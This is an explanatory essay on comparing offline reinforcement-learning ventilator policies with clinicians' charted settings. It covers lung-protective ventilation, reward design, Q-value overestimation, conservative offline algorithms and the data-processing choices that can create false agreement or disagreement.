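# Comparing Learned Ventilator Policies with Clinicians' Recorded Choices

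## Ventilator settings, intensive-care records and learned policies

A mechanical ventilator pushes gas into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. The patient is usually in an intensive care unit (ICU), often sedated, with a tube in the windpipe. A clinician sets the size, oxygen content, pressure and frequency of the breaths, and adjusts them over hours and days as the patient gets better or worse. Since 2021, several research groups have used old ICU records to train software that proposes these settings. The training method, offline reinforcement learning, produces a policy, which is a rule that takes in a patient's recorded condition and returns ventilator settings. Trying an untested policy on patients would be unethical, so developers usually start by comparing its settings with the ones clinicians chose for the same patients.

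### What the clinician sets

Tidal volume is the amount of gas in one breath. Breaths that are too small let carbon dioxide build up in the blood. Larger breaths clear more of it and can bring in more oxygen, but breaths that are too large overstretch the lung. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure, much of the lung collapses or fills up and stops taking in air. *Biomedical engineer's guide to the clinical aspects of intensive care mechanical ventilation* (Major, Chiew and colleagues, 2018) gives a recommended range of 4 to 8 mL per kilogram for these patients.

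The kilograms are not the patient's real ones. Lung size follows height, and a person who gains 30 kg does not grow larger lungs, so clinicians divide by predicted body weight. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm to dynamically optimize mechanical ventilation*, compute it like this:

- Men: 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4)
- Women: 45.5 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4)

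A woman 165 cm tall has a predicted body weight of 57 kg, whatever she actually weighs. At 6 mL/kg, each breath is 342 mL. If she weighs 90 kg and someone uses her actual weight by mistake, each breath is 540 mL, which is about 9.5 mL/kg of predicted weight and well above the recommended range. The formula is least reliable for badly injured lungs. Merola, Battaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* that the link between height and lung size no longer holds in ARDS. The part of the lung still taking in air can be so small that a volume within the recommended range overstretches it.

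FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the ventilator delivers, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. Too little leaves the blood short of oxygen, and too much can be toxic.

PEEP, the pressure that remains in the airway at the end of a breath, also improves oxygenation by holding the small air sacs open so that more of the lung takes part in gas exchange. With too little PEEP, unstable sacs collapse and reopen at every breath, and the shear damages them. Too much PEEP overstretches sacs that were already open and raises the pressure inside the chest, which hinders the return of blood to the heart and can lower the heart's output. Major and colleagues found no consensus on the best level, which differs between patients and within one patient over time. Clinicians most often choose it from a table that pairs PEEP with FiO2, so the two settings tend to rise and fall together.

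Respiratory rate is commonly 16 to 20 breaths a minute. Multiplied by tidal volume, it gives minute ventilation, for which 8 to 10 litres is a common adult target. Carbon dioxide builds up if the rate is too low, and the lung has little time to fill and empty if it is too high. Merola and colleagues count an excessive rate as a cause of injury in its own right. The 57 kg woman gets 8.2 litres a minute from either 18 breaths of 8 mL/kg or 24 breaths of 6 mL/kg. Lowering her tidal volume and raising her rate to compensate is a different treatment from lowering the tidal volume alone.

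Driving pressure is the plateau pressure (the airway pressure during a short pause at the end of inhalation) minus PEEP. It also equals tidal volume divided by compliance, which is how many millilitres the lungs and chest take in per cmH2O of pressure. A high driving pressure means the breath is large for the patient's lungs, while a low one means a small breath, which has its own drawbacks. Merola and colleagues cite observational studies in which patients survived more often when their driving pressure was below 15 cmH2O, and ideally below 10.

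Silva, Scharffenberg and Rocco (2023), in *Understanding the mechanisms of ventilator-induced lung injury using animal models*, sort ventilator-induced lung injury by mechanism: barotrauma and volutrauma from overstretching, atelectrauma from repeated collapse and reopening, and biotrauma, the body's response to the damage, which can affect other organs. The effects of pressure and volume are hard to separate. In early experiments that Merola and colleagues describe, Webb and Tierney severely injured rats' lungs with extreme airway pressures, but adding PEEP prevented lung swelling at the same peak pressure. Dreyfuss and colleagues later identified excessive volume as the decisive factor. Clinicians now limit both pressure and volume. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twin Verification*,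 give the usual lung-protective targets as a tidal volume of about 6 mL/kg and a plateau pressure below 30 cmH2O.

### Volume control and pressure control

The clinician sets the tidal volume in volume-controlled ventilation and the pressure in pressure-controlled ventilation. In each mode, the other variable depends on the state of the lungs.

Suppose a patient's compliance is 40 mL/cmH2O. A breath of 400 mL then needs a driving pressure of 10 cmH2O, so volume control set to 400 mL and pressure control set to 10 cmH2O deliver the same breath. Overnight the lungs get worse and compliance falls to 25 mL/cmH2O. Volume control still delivers 400 mL, but the driving pressure rises to 16 cmH2O. With pressure control, the driving pressure stays at 10 cmH2O and the breath shrinks to 250 mL. Although the settings haven't changed, the patient now risks overstretched lungs under volume control and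 too little ventilation under pressure control.

A charted tidal volume is a clinician's decision under volume control but a measurement under pressure control. Peine and colleagues therefore kept only patients whose charts contain a *set* tidal volume, which indicates volume control. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) kept both modes. Their policy outputs the mode, respiratory rate, PEEP and FiO2, plus tidal volume under volume control or driving pressure under pressure control. Yu and colleagues worked with pressure control, where no direct plateau measurement exists, and approximated driving pressure as peak inspiratory pressure minus PEEP.

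### What the records hold

The studies use a few public, de-identified databases. MIMIC-III covers 61,532 ICU stays at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-IV is its successor. The eICU database covers 200,859 stays in 335 ICUs at 208 hospitals across the United States, all from 2014 and 2015. HiRID is a European database with high time resolution.

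For every stay, each dataset includes the patient's age, sex, height and weight, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and laboratory results. The most important laboratory results here are the blood gases, which measure oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity. The charts also list fluids, drugs that support blood pressure, ventilator settings, and whether the patient died. Researchers divide these records into regular time steps, four hours long for Peine and colleagues and one hour for Yousuf and colleagues.

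The number of eICU patients left after filtering varies considerably between studies. Peine and colleagues extracted 25,086 episodes of ventilation, requiring at least 24 hours on the ventilator and a charted set tidal volume. Yousuf and colleagues required only four hours but excluded patients with no recorded value for any one of their required variables, which left 5,678 patients. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design, includes 2,168. Two policies trained on eICU may therefore have learned from rather different groups of patients.

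### One patient, three decisions

An invented case helps explain the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Suppose the 165 cm woman is on volume control for pneumonia, and her chart is divided into four-hour steps. At the first step, her oxygen saturation is 87%, and the clinician sets a tidal volume of 8 mL/kg, a PEEP of 5 cmH2O and an FiO2 of 60%. At the second step, her saturation is 90%, and the clinician raises PEEP to 8 cmH2O and lowers the tidal volume to 7 mL/kg. At the third step, her saturation is 95%, and the clinician lowers FiO2 to 50%. For simplicity, the record ends there, and she is alive 90 days later.

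Her *state* at each step is the set of recorded facts that the method may use, including her saturation. Yousuf and colleagues use 26 variables and Peine and colleagues use 44. The *action* is the whole combination of settings, so "8 mL/kg, PEEP 5, FiO2 60%" is a single action. Researchers choose which settings to include. VentAI, the policy of Peine and colleagues, outputs tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2 but not respiratory rate, although a supplementary analysis adds it. Without that addition, when VentAI outputs a lower tidal volume than the clinician's, it doesn't specify whether the rate should go up.

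The *reward* is a number attached to each step. If survival is all that counts, hers are 0, 0 and +1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.75, the return from her first step is 0.75² × 1, or about 0.56. From the second step it is 0.75, and from the third it is 1. The choice of γ has a large effect over many steps. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, settled on 0.75 for their policy, DeepVent, which covers the first 72 hours of ventilation in four-hour steps. Over 18 such steps, a γ of 0.75 leaves less than 1% of the final reward in the return from the first step. With the 0.99 that Yousuf and colleagues used for one of their policies, about 84% would remain.

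A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Researchers call the pattern in the clinicians' charted choices the *behaviour policy*. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Once a method has Q-values for every action available at the woman's second step, the learned policy selects the action with the highest Q-value.

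Q-learning, the family of methods behind VentAI and DeepVent, estimates these values by repeated small corrections:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate for the clinician's action at the second step is 0.50, and the highest estimate at the third is 0.80. The reward between the two steps is 0, so with γ = 0.75 the target is 0.60. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves from 0.50 to 0.51. Over many passes through many patients' records, the final outcomes come to affect the estimates for early decisions.

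### Learning without touching a patient

Reinforcement learning software usually learns by trial and error, taking actions and adjusting to the results. On a ventilator, this would mean giving patients bad settings to find out that they are bad. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed file of transitions, each made up of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The invented patient contributes three transitions.

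The file records what happened after her PEEP was set to 8 at the second step, but not what would have happened at 12. The method has to estimate that from other patients who were in a similar state and did get 12, which works to the extent that such patients exist. But the maximum in the Q-learning formula also includes actions that clinicians rarely took, and it tends to select those whose values are overestimated.

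Behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what the clinician did, appears safer than reinforcement learning. As Kondrup and colleagues note, such a model can at best imitate clinicians. Reinforcement learning can recommend settings that differ from the clinicians' choices, which is why researchers use it and why its recommendations need to be checked against those choices.

### Survival and ventilator-free days as rewards

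The reward determines what the policy is trained to achieve, and survival is the obvious choice. Peine and colleagues gave +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died, counting deaths within 90 days in MIMIC-III and deaths in hospital in eICU, which has no 90-day figure. Kondrup and colleagues used +1 and −1 for survival and death at 90 days.

One number at the end of three days is thin guidance, so Kondrup and colleagues added a small reward at every step, based on the change in the APACHE II score. This is a standard measure of how far a patient's vital signs and laboratory values lie from the healthy range. They first took FiO2 and respiratory rate out of the score, because leaving them in could have rewarded the policy for choosing normal-looking settings. (Their formula as printed gives a positive reward when the score rises, that is, when the patient gets sicker. The stated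 aim is the opposite, so this is presumably a slip of sign.)

Yousuf and colleagues have a more basic objection to mortality, which is that an ICU patient's death depends heavily on the underlying disease and other illnesses, and much less on the ventilator. They prefer *ventilator-free days*, an outcome used in clinical trials. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* (2023) sets out the common 28-day version, in which a patient who comes off the ventilator at day 10, stays off it and is alive at day 28 scores 18. A patient who dies before day 28, or is still on the ventilator at day 28, scores 0.

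Yehya, Harhay and colleagues (2019), in *Reappraisal of Ventilator-Free Days in Critical Care Research*, call ventilator-free days hard to understand and analyse because the measure combines mortality and time on the ventilator. A group with 10% mortality and a median of 14 days on the ventilator among survivors can have the same score, 10, as a group with 20% mortality and a median of 10 days. The mean can also mislead. In HARP-2, a trial of simvastatin in acute lung injury, the mean was 12.0 ventilator-free days, but most scores were clustered at 0 and around 25, and very few patients were near the mean. Definitions of the measure also vary. A review of ICU studies found thirteen among the 34 reports that gave one.

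Yousuf and colleagues use a different reward. A patient who leaves the ventilator on day 10 and dies on day 20 would score 0 under the usual rule but scores 10 under theirs, which distinguishes this patient from one who dies on the ventilator. They spread the resulting reward over every step, subtract 1 per step to discourage long ventilation, and add as much as 1 for keeping measurements such as blood acidity and oxygen saturation within safe ranges.

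They then tested whether the learned Q-values reflected those safe ranges. With their safe-range reward, the average Q-value of an episode correlated with time in the safe ranges at 0.37. With a ±100 mortality reward, the correlation was −0.04, and adding the safe-range reward to the mortality reward raised it only to 0.04, presumably because rewards of at most 1 are negligible next to 100. Two policies trained on the same charts can therefore differ from clinicians' choices simply because their designers rewarded different things, though these results don't prove that patients would do better under either reward.

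### Two columns of settings

In its simplest form, the comparison takes the recorded states one at a time, feeds each to the policy, and writes the output next to what the clinician did. For the invented patient, with equally invented policy outputs, it could look like this (tidal volume in mL/kg, PEEP in cmH2O):

| Hour | Oxygen saturation | Clinician: Vt / PEEP / FiO2 | Policy: Vt / PEEP / FiO2 |
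|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 8 / 5 / 60% | 6 / 8 / 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 7 / 8 / 60% | 6 / 8 / 55% |
| 8 | 95% | 7 / 8 / 50% | 6 / 8 / 50% |

The right-hand column shows the policy's separate outputs for three situations that the clinician's treatment produced, so it cannot be read downwards as a course of treatment. The saturation of 90% at hour 4, for example, followed the clinician's settings at hour 0. If the policy's settings had been used instead, the patient would have been in some other state at hour 4, and the policy's output there might have been different. Her survival is an outcome of the settings in the left-hand column only.

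Peine and colleagues published two real cases, a man of 46 with end-stage kidney disease and a man of 82 from a cardiac surgery unit, each followed for 72 hours. Clinicians changed the first man's settings 16 times, while VentAI's output changed 23 times. For the second man, the counts were 5 and 25. They call both recorded treatments almost static, which describes the second man's treatment better than the first's. Both men died, so the recorded treatment had a reward of −100 in each case. They report rewards of +96 and +98 for VentAI's settings, but these can only be model estimates, since neither man received those settings.

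## Why departures from clinicians' choices are treated as a warning

When a learned policy's choice for a patient differs from the clinician's, researchers usually count the difference against the policy. They do this for four reasons, which are worth considering separately because each has a different weakness.

### Rare settings and overestimated values

Suppose that 644 patients in the records were once in the same state, and that their clinicians chose among four tidal volumes. To keep things simple, this was the last decision before the outcome, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The Q-value of each setting is then just the chance of survival. The numbers are invented:

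| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | Patients | True chance of survival | Survivors in the records | Estimated Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | 0.70 | 284 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.66 | 130 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.60 | 23 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 |

The worst setting has the highest estimate because three of its four patients happened to survive. If each patient's true chance of survival is one half, at least three of four survive about 31% of the time. With ten such settings, each as bad and as rarely tried as 12 mL/kg, the chance that at least one has an estimated survival rate of 75% or more is about 98%. Real policies have many more options. The one Yu and colleagues trained selects from 13,440 combinations of settings.

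The error then spreads to earlier decisions because Q-learning uses the highest estimate, 0.75, in the target for the previous step. With γ = 0.75, that target is 0.56, but the correct figure would be 0.38 if the patient really got 12 mL/kg next.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the underlying problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. A neural network returns a Q-value for a tidal volume of 14 mL/kg even if no patient in the data received it, and that value can be arbitrarily wrong. The errors go in both directions, but choosing the action with the highest Q-value favours overestimates. Offline, nobody tries the overestimated action and sees it do badly, so the error goes uncorrected.

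Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated hopping robot. They gave a standard algorithm a million steps recorded from an expert controller. The algorithm soon moved away from the expert's actions, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In another experiment, two learners trained on the same data, but only one had collected it. The other did much worse in every trial.

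The same overestimation occurs with ventilator records. The highest possible return in Yu and colleagues' evaluation is 1, yet the average estimate for DDQN, which has no constraint keeping it near the data, was well above 1 in out-of-distribution cases. The three constrained methods they tested stayed below 1. Staying below 1 is a rather lenient test, since an estimate of 0.9 would pass even if the policy's true value were 0.4.

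This is an argument against rare settings, not against disagreement with clinicians. In the example, a policy that outputs 8 mL/kg departs from what most clinicians did, but its estimate rests on 200 patients. The argument also shows only that the value of a rare setting is unknown, and some rare settings may be good.

### Settings that clinicians avoid

Yousuf and colleagues argue that when a combination of ventilator settings is missing from the data, it is because clinicians avoid it. Their example is a very low tidal volume with a very low FiO2, which clinicians know, without trying it, would leave the patient short of oxygen. Yousuf and colleagues removed all unseen combinations from the options of their discrete policy.

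If clinicians are right to avoid a setting, the records are misleading. The better clinicians are at avoiding a dangerous setting, the less evidence of its danger the records contain. The data look the same whether nobody tried a setting because it would kill the patient or nobody happened to try it.

The argument holds only if clinicians know which settings are dangerous and avoid them for that reason. The second condition is often doubtful. For example, a combination of PEEP and FiO2 may be rare only because it isn't in the table that clinicians use.

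Common settings are not necessarily safe. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which only about 37–42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation. Yousuf and colleagues concede that their policies may still propose an unsafe setting that clinicians used.

### What the clinician saw and never charted

A policy's input is a row of numbers. The 26 variables used by Yousuf and colleagues include no chest X-ray, no description of how hard the patient is struggling to breathe, and no note that the patient is about to go to the operating theatre. Some of the numbers also aren't current measurements. For variables with 30% to 95% of their values missing, Kondrup and colleagues carried the last value forward up to a time limit, and used the mean if there was no earlier value. A clinician may therefore have been looking at a patient in obvious distress while the policy's input held an old reading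 or an average.

Missing information also distorts the Q-values. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with the same charted state, 80 look comfortable, so their clinicians set FiO2 to 40%, and 72 survive. The other 20 look grey and exhausted, so their clinicians set it to 70%, and 12 survive. The estimated Q-values are 0.90 for 40% oxygen and 0.60 for 70%, so a policy trained on these records would output 40% for all 100 patients. For the 20 sicker patients, that would be a dangerous departure from their clinicians' choice.

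More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because sicker patients would still get more oxygen. Algorithms that keep a policy near the data wouldn't help much either, since 40% is the most common choice in this state.

The argument that clinicians had reasons that aren't in the chart can be used to defend any choice they made. A clinician who left a setting unchanged all night may have had such a reason, or may have been busy with another patient, and nobody can tell which from the records alone. The argument is a reason to ask a clinician about a particular disagreement, but it can't settle whether the clinician or the policy was correct.

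### Advice that clinicians won't follow

Kondrup and colleagues suggest introducing DeepVent as a tool whose recommendations physicians can accept or reject. Even a good recommendation then helps patients only if physicians accept it. Yousuf and colleagues therefore expect clinicians to be more willing to adopt the policy that stays closest to recorded practice.

This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They also worry about nearly the opposite problem, that a recommendation could bias clinicians' decisions, so that they sometimes follow advice they should have rejected. Even if clinicians do reject unfamiliar advice, that doesn't show whether the advice is safe. A bad recommendation that matches a clinician's bad habit would be especially easy to accept.

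### How much evidence a departure needs

One objection to treating departures as a warning is that a policy that never departs from clinicians' choices cannot improve on them. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, write that offline learning has to both improve on the recorded behaviour and stay near it, and that these aims conflict.

The usual reply is that departures are acceptable if larger ones have proportionally stronger evidence. The size of a departure is better measured by how rarely clinicians made the choice than by the difference in millilitres. In the table of tidal volumes, always choosing 6 mL/kg would change the treatment of 244 patients and raise the true survival rate from 68% to 70%. The evidence for that change comes from 400 patients, compared with four for always choosing 12 mL/kg.

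A policy can use only settings that clinicians often chose and still improve on their decisions by choosing the better ones more consistently. Offline algorithms try to allow this kind of departure while preventing the policy from choosing settings that clinicians rarely used.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, limits the actions a policy can choose. One network learns to generate actions like those recorded for a given state. BCQ draws several candidates from it, adjusts each within a small range, and selects the one with the highest Q-value. This is close to imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) added a version for discrete actions, which suits ventilator settings that researchers have sorted into bins.

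**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)**, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the options open and changes the values. Training minimises the usual squared error between each Q-value and its target, plus a penalty averaged over the recorded states:

penalty = α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_clinician) ]

The sum runs over all available actions. Its logarithm is a smooth approximation of the maximum Q-value, so it is large if any action has a high Q-value. The last term is the Q-value of the setting the clinician chose. Minimising the penalty therefore lowers high Q-values in general and raises those of recorded choices.

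Exponentiating the four Q-values in the table and dividing each result by the total gives shares of 26%, 24%, 23% and 27%. The clinicians' shares were 62%, 31%, 6% and 0.6%. The penalty lowers a Q-value if its share is above the clinicians' share and raises it if the share is below, so 10 and 12 mL/kg go down while 6 and 8 mL/kg go up. On its own, the penalty would keep changing the Q-values until the two sets of shares matched. The squared-error term counteracts this, and α sets the balance between the two. Kondrup and colleagues used an α of 0.1 and Yousuf and colleagues used 10, but these values aren't directly comparable because the rewards are on different scales.

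Kumar and colleagues also prove, for a close variant of this penalty, that training amounts to maximising the return estimated from the data minus a charge for differing from the behaviour policy. In each state the charge is proportional to

D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × [ π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learned policy takes action a, and π_β(a|s) is the clinicians' share. For a policy that always takes the same action, D is 1 divided by the clinicians' share of that action, minus 1. This comes to 0.61 for 6 mL/kg and 160 for 12 mL/kg.

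Their bound on how much worse the policy could be than the clinicians follows the same logic. Its sampling-error term grows with √(D + 1) and shrinks with the square root of the number of records for the state. For a policy with a single action, these combine into 1/√n, where n is the number of times clinicians took that action in that state. The term is ten times larger for 12 mL/kg than for 6 mL/kg. The bound expresses the "evidence in proportion" reply mathematically, but it assumes that the state contains everything relevant, so it doesn't account for what the clinician saw but never charted.

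**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)**, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, never needs the Q-value of an unseen action during training. It has three parts:

1. It estimates the value of each state as a lopsided average, called an expectile, of the Q-values of the recorded actions. With the setting that Yousuf and colleagues chose (τ = 0.8), deviations above the average count four times as much as deviations below it. In the table this gives 0.70, compared with an ordinary average of 0.68 and a maximum of 0.75. Four lucky patients are too few to move it much.
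2. It uses this state value in the Q-learning target, where ordinary Q-learning uses the maximum.
3. It trains the policy to imitate clinicians, giving each recorded choice a weight of exp(β × (Q-value − state value)), so that better-than-average choices count for more.

With β = 0, the policy simply imitates the clinicians. Raising β to 10 increases the share of 6 mL/kg choices from the clinicians' 62% to 76%, but the share of 12 mL/kg choices only from 0.6% to 1.1%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that offline learning can improve on the data without explicitly maximising over unsupported actions.

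**The ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC)**, from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021), trains many Q-networks and uses their lowest estimate. The networks tend to disagree more about rare actions than common ones. With ten networks, the lowest estimate is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the estimates for 12 mL/kg averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.15, EDAC would use about 0.52. If those for 6 mL/kg averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.01, it would use about 0.69.

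Networks can also give similar value estimates by chance for an action that none of them has data on. An and colleagues found that one simulated task needed 500 networks, so EDAC adds a training term that makes the networks differ more, which cuts the number needed to about a tenth. Of these four methods, EDAC leaves the most room for departures, because it permits an unfamiliar action as long as the networks all give it a high value. An and colleagues criticize other methods for often staying too close to the data.

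### Closeness that training produces

Kondrup and colleagues treat the similarity between DeepVent's settings and physicians' usual ranges as a sign of safety. But DeepVent was trained with CQL, which penalises settings that physicians rarely chose, so the similarity shows that the training worked as designed. Checking for it is useful because its absence would point to a bug or a badly chosen α. It is weak evidence that the policy is safe, though, because much the same similarity would appear if the recorded clinicians had been treating patients badly.

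Developers can favor closeness to clinicians' choices a second time when they choose which version of a policy to keep. Yousuf and colleagues saved many versions during training, kept the top 10% by policy coverage (how well the records cover the policy's choices), and then selected the one with the highest estimated return. Yu and colleagues' method, T-CQL, increases the CQL penalty on unfamiliar settings when the model is uncertain about a patient. Among the policies they compared, T-CQL came closest to clinicians' overall pattern of settings. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that T-CQL learned meaningful strategies, but the stronger penalty could produce the same result.

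The constraints don't hold equally well on clinical data. Yousuf and colleagues measured coverage as the average log-likelihood of a policy's choices under a model of the recorded ones, so higher numbers mean more familiar choices:

| Policy | Coverage | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | not given | −8.83 |
| IQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
| CQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| EDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |

CQL's coverage figure is hard to interpret because the policy outputs bins, which Yousuf and colleagues had to convert back to exact values. A similar conversion lowered IQL's coverage from −0.38 to −35.99. EDAC needed no conversion, so its low coverage reflects real departures from the records. Yousuf and colleagues kept EDAC's diversity term small to stop training from diverging, which may have loosened the constraint on such departures.

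The estimated return rises as coverage falls. These numbers could mean that policies that depart further from clinicians' choices are better, or that their values are more overestimated, as the argument from rare settings would lead us to expect.

Staying close to clinicians' choices doesn't guarantee that a policy is as safe as they are. Yu and colleagues ran their policies on 98 digital twins, which are physiological simulators calibrated to patient data, and checked whether oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure stayed within limits. The recorded clinicians' policy met all the limits 43.9% of the time. The three constrained policies, T-CQL, BCQ and CQL, did so 48.0%, 41.8% and 34.7% of the time, and the unconstrained DDQN 22.4%. BCQ trailed the clinicians by only about two simulated patients, which means little. T-CQL's lead was also small, at about four patients, while CQL fell short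 by about nine. In this simulation, all three constrained policies did better than DDQN, but BCQ and CQL still scored below the clinicians whose records they had learned from.

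## Turning charted settings into actions that can be compared

An ICU chart records settings and measurements at irregular times. Before researchers can compare a clinician with a policy, they have to convert these entries into actions in the reinforcement learning sense, with one combination of settings for each time step. Each choice they make in the conversion can create a false disagreement between the clinician and the policy or hide a real one.

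### Set and delivered tidal volume

A chart often has two tidal volumes, the one the clinician set and the one the ventilator measured. They can differ even under volume control. Peine and colleagues mention that severely restricted lungs may never take in the set volume, and that the patient's level of consciousness also matters.

Suppose a clinician sets 420 mL for a woman of 160 cm, but only 340 mL reaches her lungs. The setting is 8.0 mL/kg and the delivered breath is 6.5 mL/kg. If researchers take the measured volume as the clinician's action, a policy that outputs 6.5 mL/kg appears to agree with the clinician, even though it has proposed a setting lower than the clinician's 8.0 and she might receive even less than 6.5.

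Yousuf and colleagues treat the set tidal volume as part of the action and the observed volume as part of the patient's state. Their observed volumes range from 80 to 2,040 mL, and 2,040 mL would be 39 mL/kg for this woman. Nobody ordered a breath that large, so a comparison based on measured volumes would attribute decisions to clinicians that they did not make.

They also limit the set volume to between 3 and 12 mL/kg, which excludes the clinicians' largest breaths from the comparison. Peine and colleagues' published figures for VentAI's test data imply that clinicians set more than 12.5 mL/kg in about 2% of decisions.

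### Ventilation mode

Under pressure control, clinicians don't set a tidal volume, so researchers compare pressures. A driving pressure of 15 cmH2O gives a breath of about 450 mL if the patient's compliance is 30 mL/cmH2O, and 900 mL if it is 60. Researchers count the choice of driving pressure as the same for both patients.

In a hypothetical group with equal numbers of patients at each compliance, clinicians set 15 cmH2O for the stiff lungs and 10 for the others, which gives breaths of 450 and 600 mL. A policy that swaps the two pressures gives breaths of 300 and 900 mL. The two pressure histograms are identical, since half the settings are 10 and half are 15 in both.

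Some of the difference in volume may be harmless, because taller people have larger lungs and usually higher compliance. The 450 mL breath is 8.6 mL/kg for the 160 cm woman, and 900 mL is 10.7 mL/kg for a 190 cm man, but 900 mL would be 17 mL/kg for the woman. To detect a volume that is too large for the patient, researchers have to estimate each patient's compliance and compare the volumes that the pressures would produce.

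For data that mixes both modes, Yousuf and colleagues have a rule that assigns a "not applicable" bin to whichever of tidal volume and driving pressure the clinician doesn't set. But they turned this rule off for the policies they reported because it made converting bins back into numbers awkward and, they write, didn't affect final performance.

If every action includes both a tidal volume and a driving pressure, even though the clinician set only one of them, a policy can disagree with the clinician about a number that has no effect in the patient's current mode. It can also output an impossible pair. For example, a volume of 450 mL with a driving pressure of 15 cmH2O implies a compliance of 30 mL/cmH2O. If the patient's compliance is 60 mL/cmH2O, no ventilator can deliver both.

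### Body weight and missing heights

The woman of 160 cm has a predicted body weight of 52.4 kg, so a breath of 450 mL is 8.6 mL/kg. If she weighs 85 kg and researchers divide by that instead, the same breath becomes 5.3 mL/kg, and a breath well above the usual lung-protective target appears to be below it. Her actual weight would be close to the mean among VentAI's MIMIC-III patients, which was 85.7 kg.

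Heights are sometimes missing from the chart. Filling the gap with an average of 170 cm, for example, raises her predicted weight to 61.5 kg and lowers the calculated breath size to 7.3 mL/kg. This error makes breaths look smaller than they are in short patients and larger than they are in tall ones, so it hides overly large breaths in short patients, who are the most likely to get them.

Yousuf and colleagues excluded patients with no charted height. This avoids inventing heights but changes which patients are compared. The heights in their data range from 155 to 200 cm. Many women are shorter than 155 cm, and a tidal volume of 450 mL would be 10.4 mL/kg for a woman of 150 cm. If clinicians tended to use similar volumes regardless of height, leaving out the shortest patients makes their recorded practice look better than it was.

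### Several values in one time window

A time step of one to four hours can contain several values of the same setting. Suppose a patient gets 100% oxygen for an hour after a sudden deterioration, then 60% for an hour, then 50% for two hours. The recorded FiO2 depends on the length of the window and on how researchers reduce several values to one:

| Window | Mean | Median | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
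| One hour | 100, 60, 50, 50 | 100, 60, 50, 50 | 100, 60, 50, 50 |
| Two hours | 80, 50 | 80, 50 | 60, 50 |
| Four hours | 65 | 55 | 50 |

With four-hour windows, a policy that outputs 50% agrees with the clinician if researchers use the last value, but is 15 percentage points lower than the clinician if they use the mean. Nobody set 65% or 55%. The brief use of 100% oxygen, probably the most important decision of the four hours, does not appear in any version of the last row.

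Peine and colleagues averaged or summed the values in each time window, depending on the variable. Yousuf and colleagues first preferred the more clinically relevant measurement, based for example on how staff collected it. If several numbers remained, they took the median. For categories such as ventilation mode, they took the category that lasted longest, so an hour with 40 minutes of volume control and 20 minutes of pressure control counts as volume control.

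A window can also obscure the order of cause and effect. For example, a patient's saturation might be 84% on an FiO2 of 40% for the first 20 minutes of a four-hour window. The clinician then raises FiO2 to 80%, and the saturation rises to 96% and stays there. If researchers average both the state and the action over this window, the record shows a saturation of 95% and an FiO2 of 77%. The clinician seems to have given too much oxygen, and a policy that outputs 50% looks better, but the saturation was 95% only because the clinician had already raised FiO2.

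One-hour windows reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the first hour, saturation would average 92% and FiO2 67%, so the 84% saturation that prompted the decision would still be missing. It would be safer to pair each state with settings chosen after it.

The policy may have information that the clinician lacked. Peine and colleagues concede that some laboratory values in their records might not have been available in time at the bedside. If blood was drawn at 2:00 and the result came back at 3:30, but the record lists the result at 2:00, the policy can use it 90 minutes before the clinician could.

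Shorter windows also produce more rows per decision. If a clinician leaves the settings unchanged for eight hours, the record has two rows at four-hour steps and eight at one-hour steps. The 12,572 patients in the combined data of Yousuf and colleagues were ventilated for a total of 1,252,505 hours, an average of about 100 hours each. At one-hour steps, a patient ventilated for 30 days contributes 720 rows, while one ventilated for four hours contributes four. Unless researchers reweight the rows, the comparison mostly reflects long stays and unchanged settings.

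### Carrying old values forward

Both groups filled gaps by repeating the last known value. This is usually correct for a setting, because a ventilator keeps its PEEP until someone changes it, but a repeated measurement becomes less reliable with each hour.

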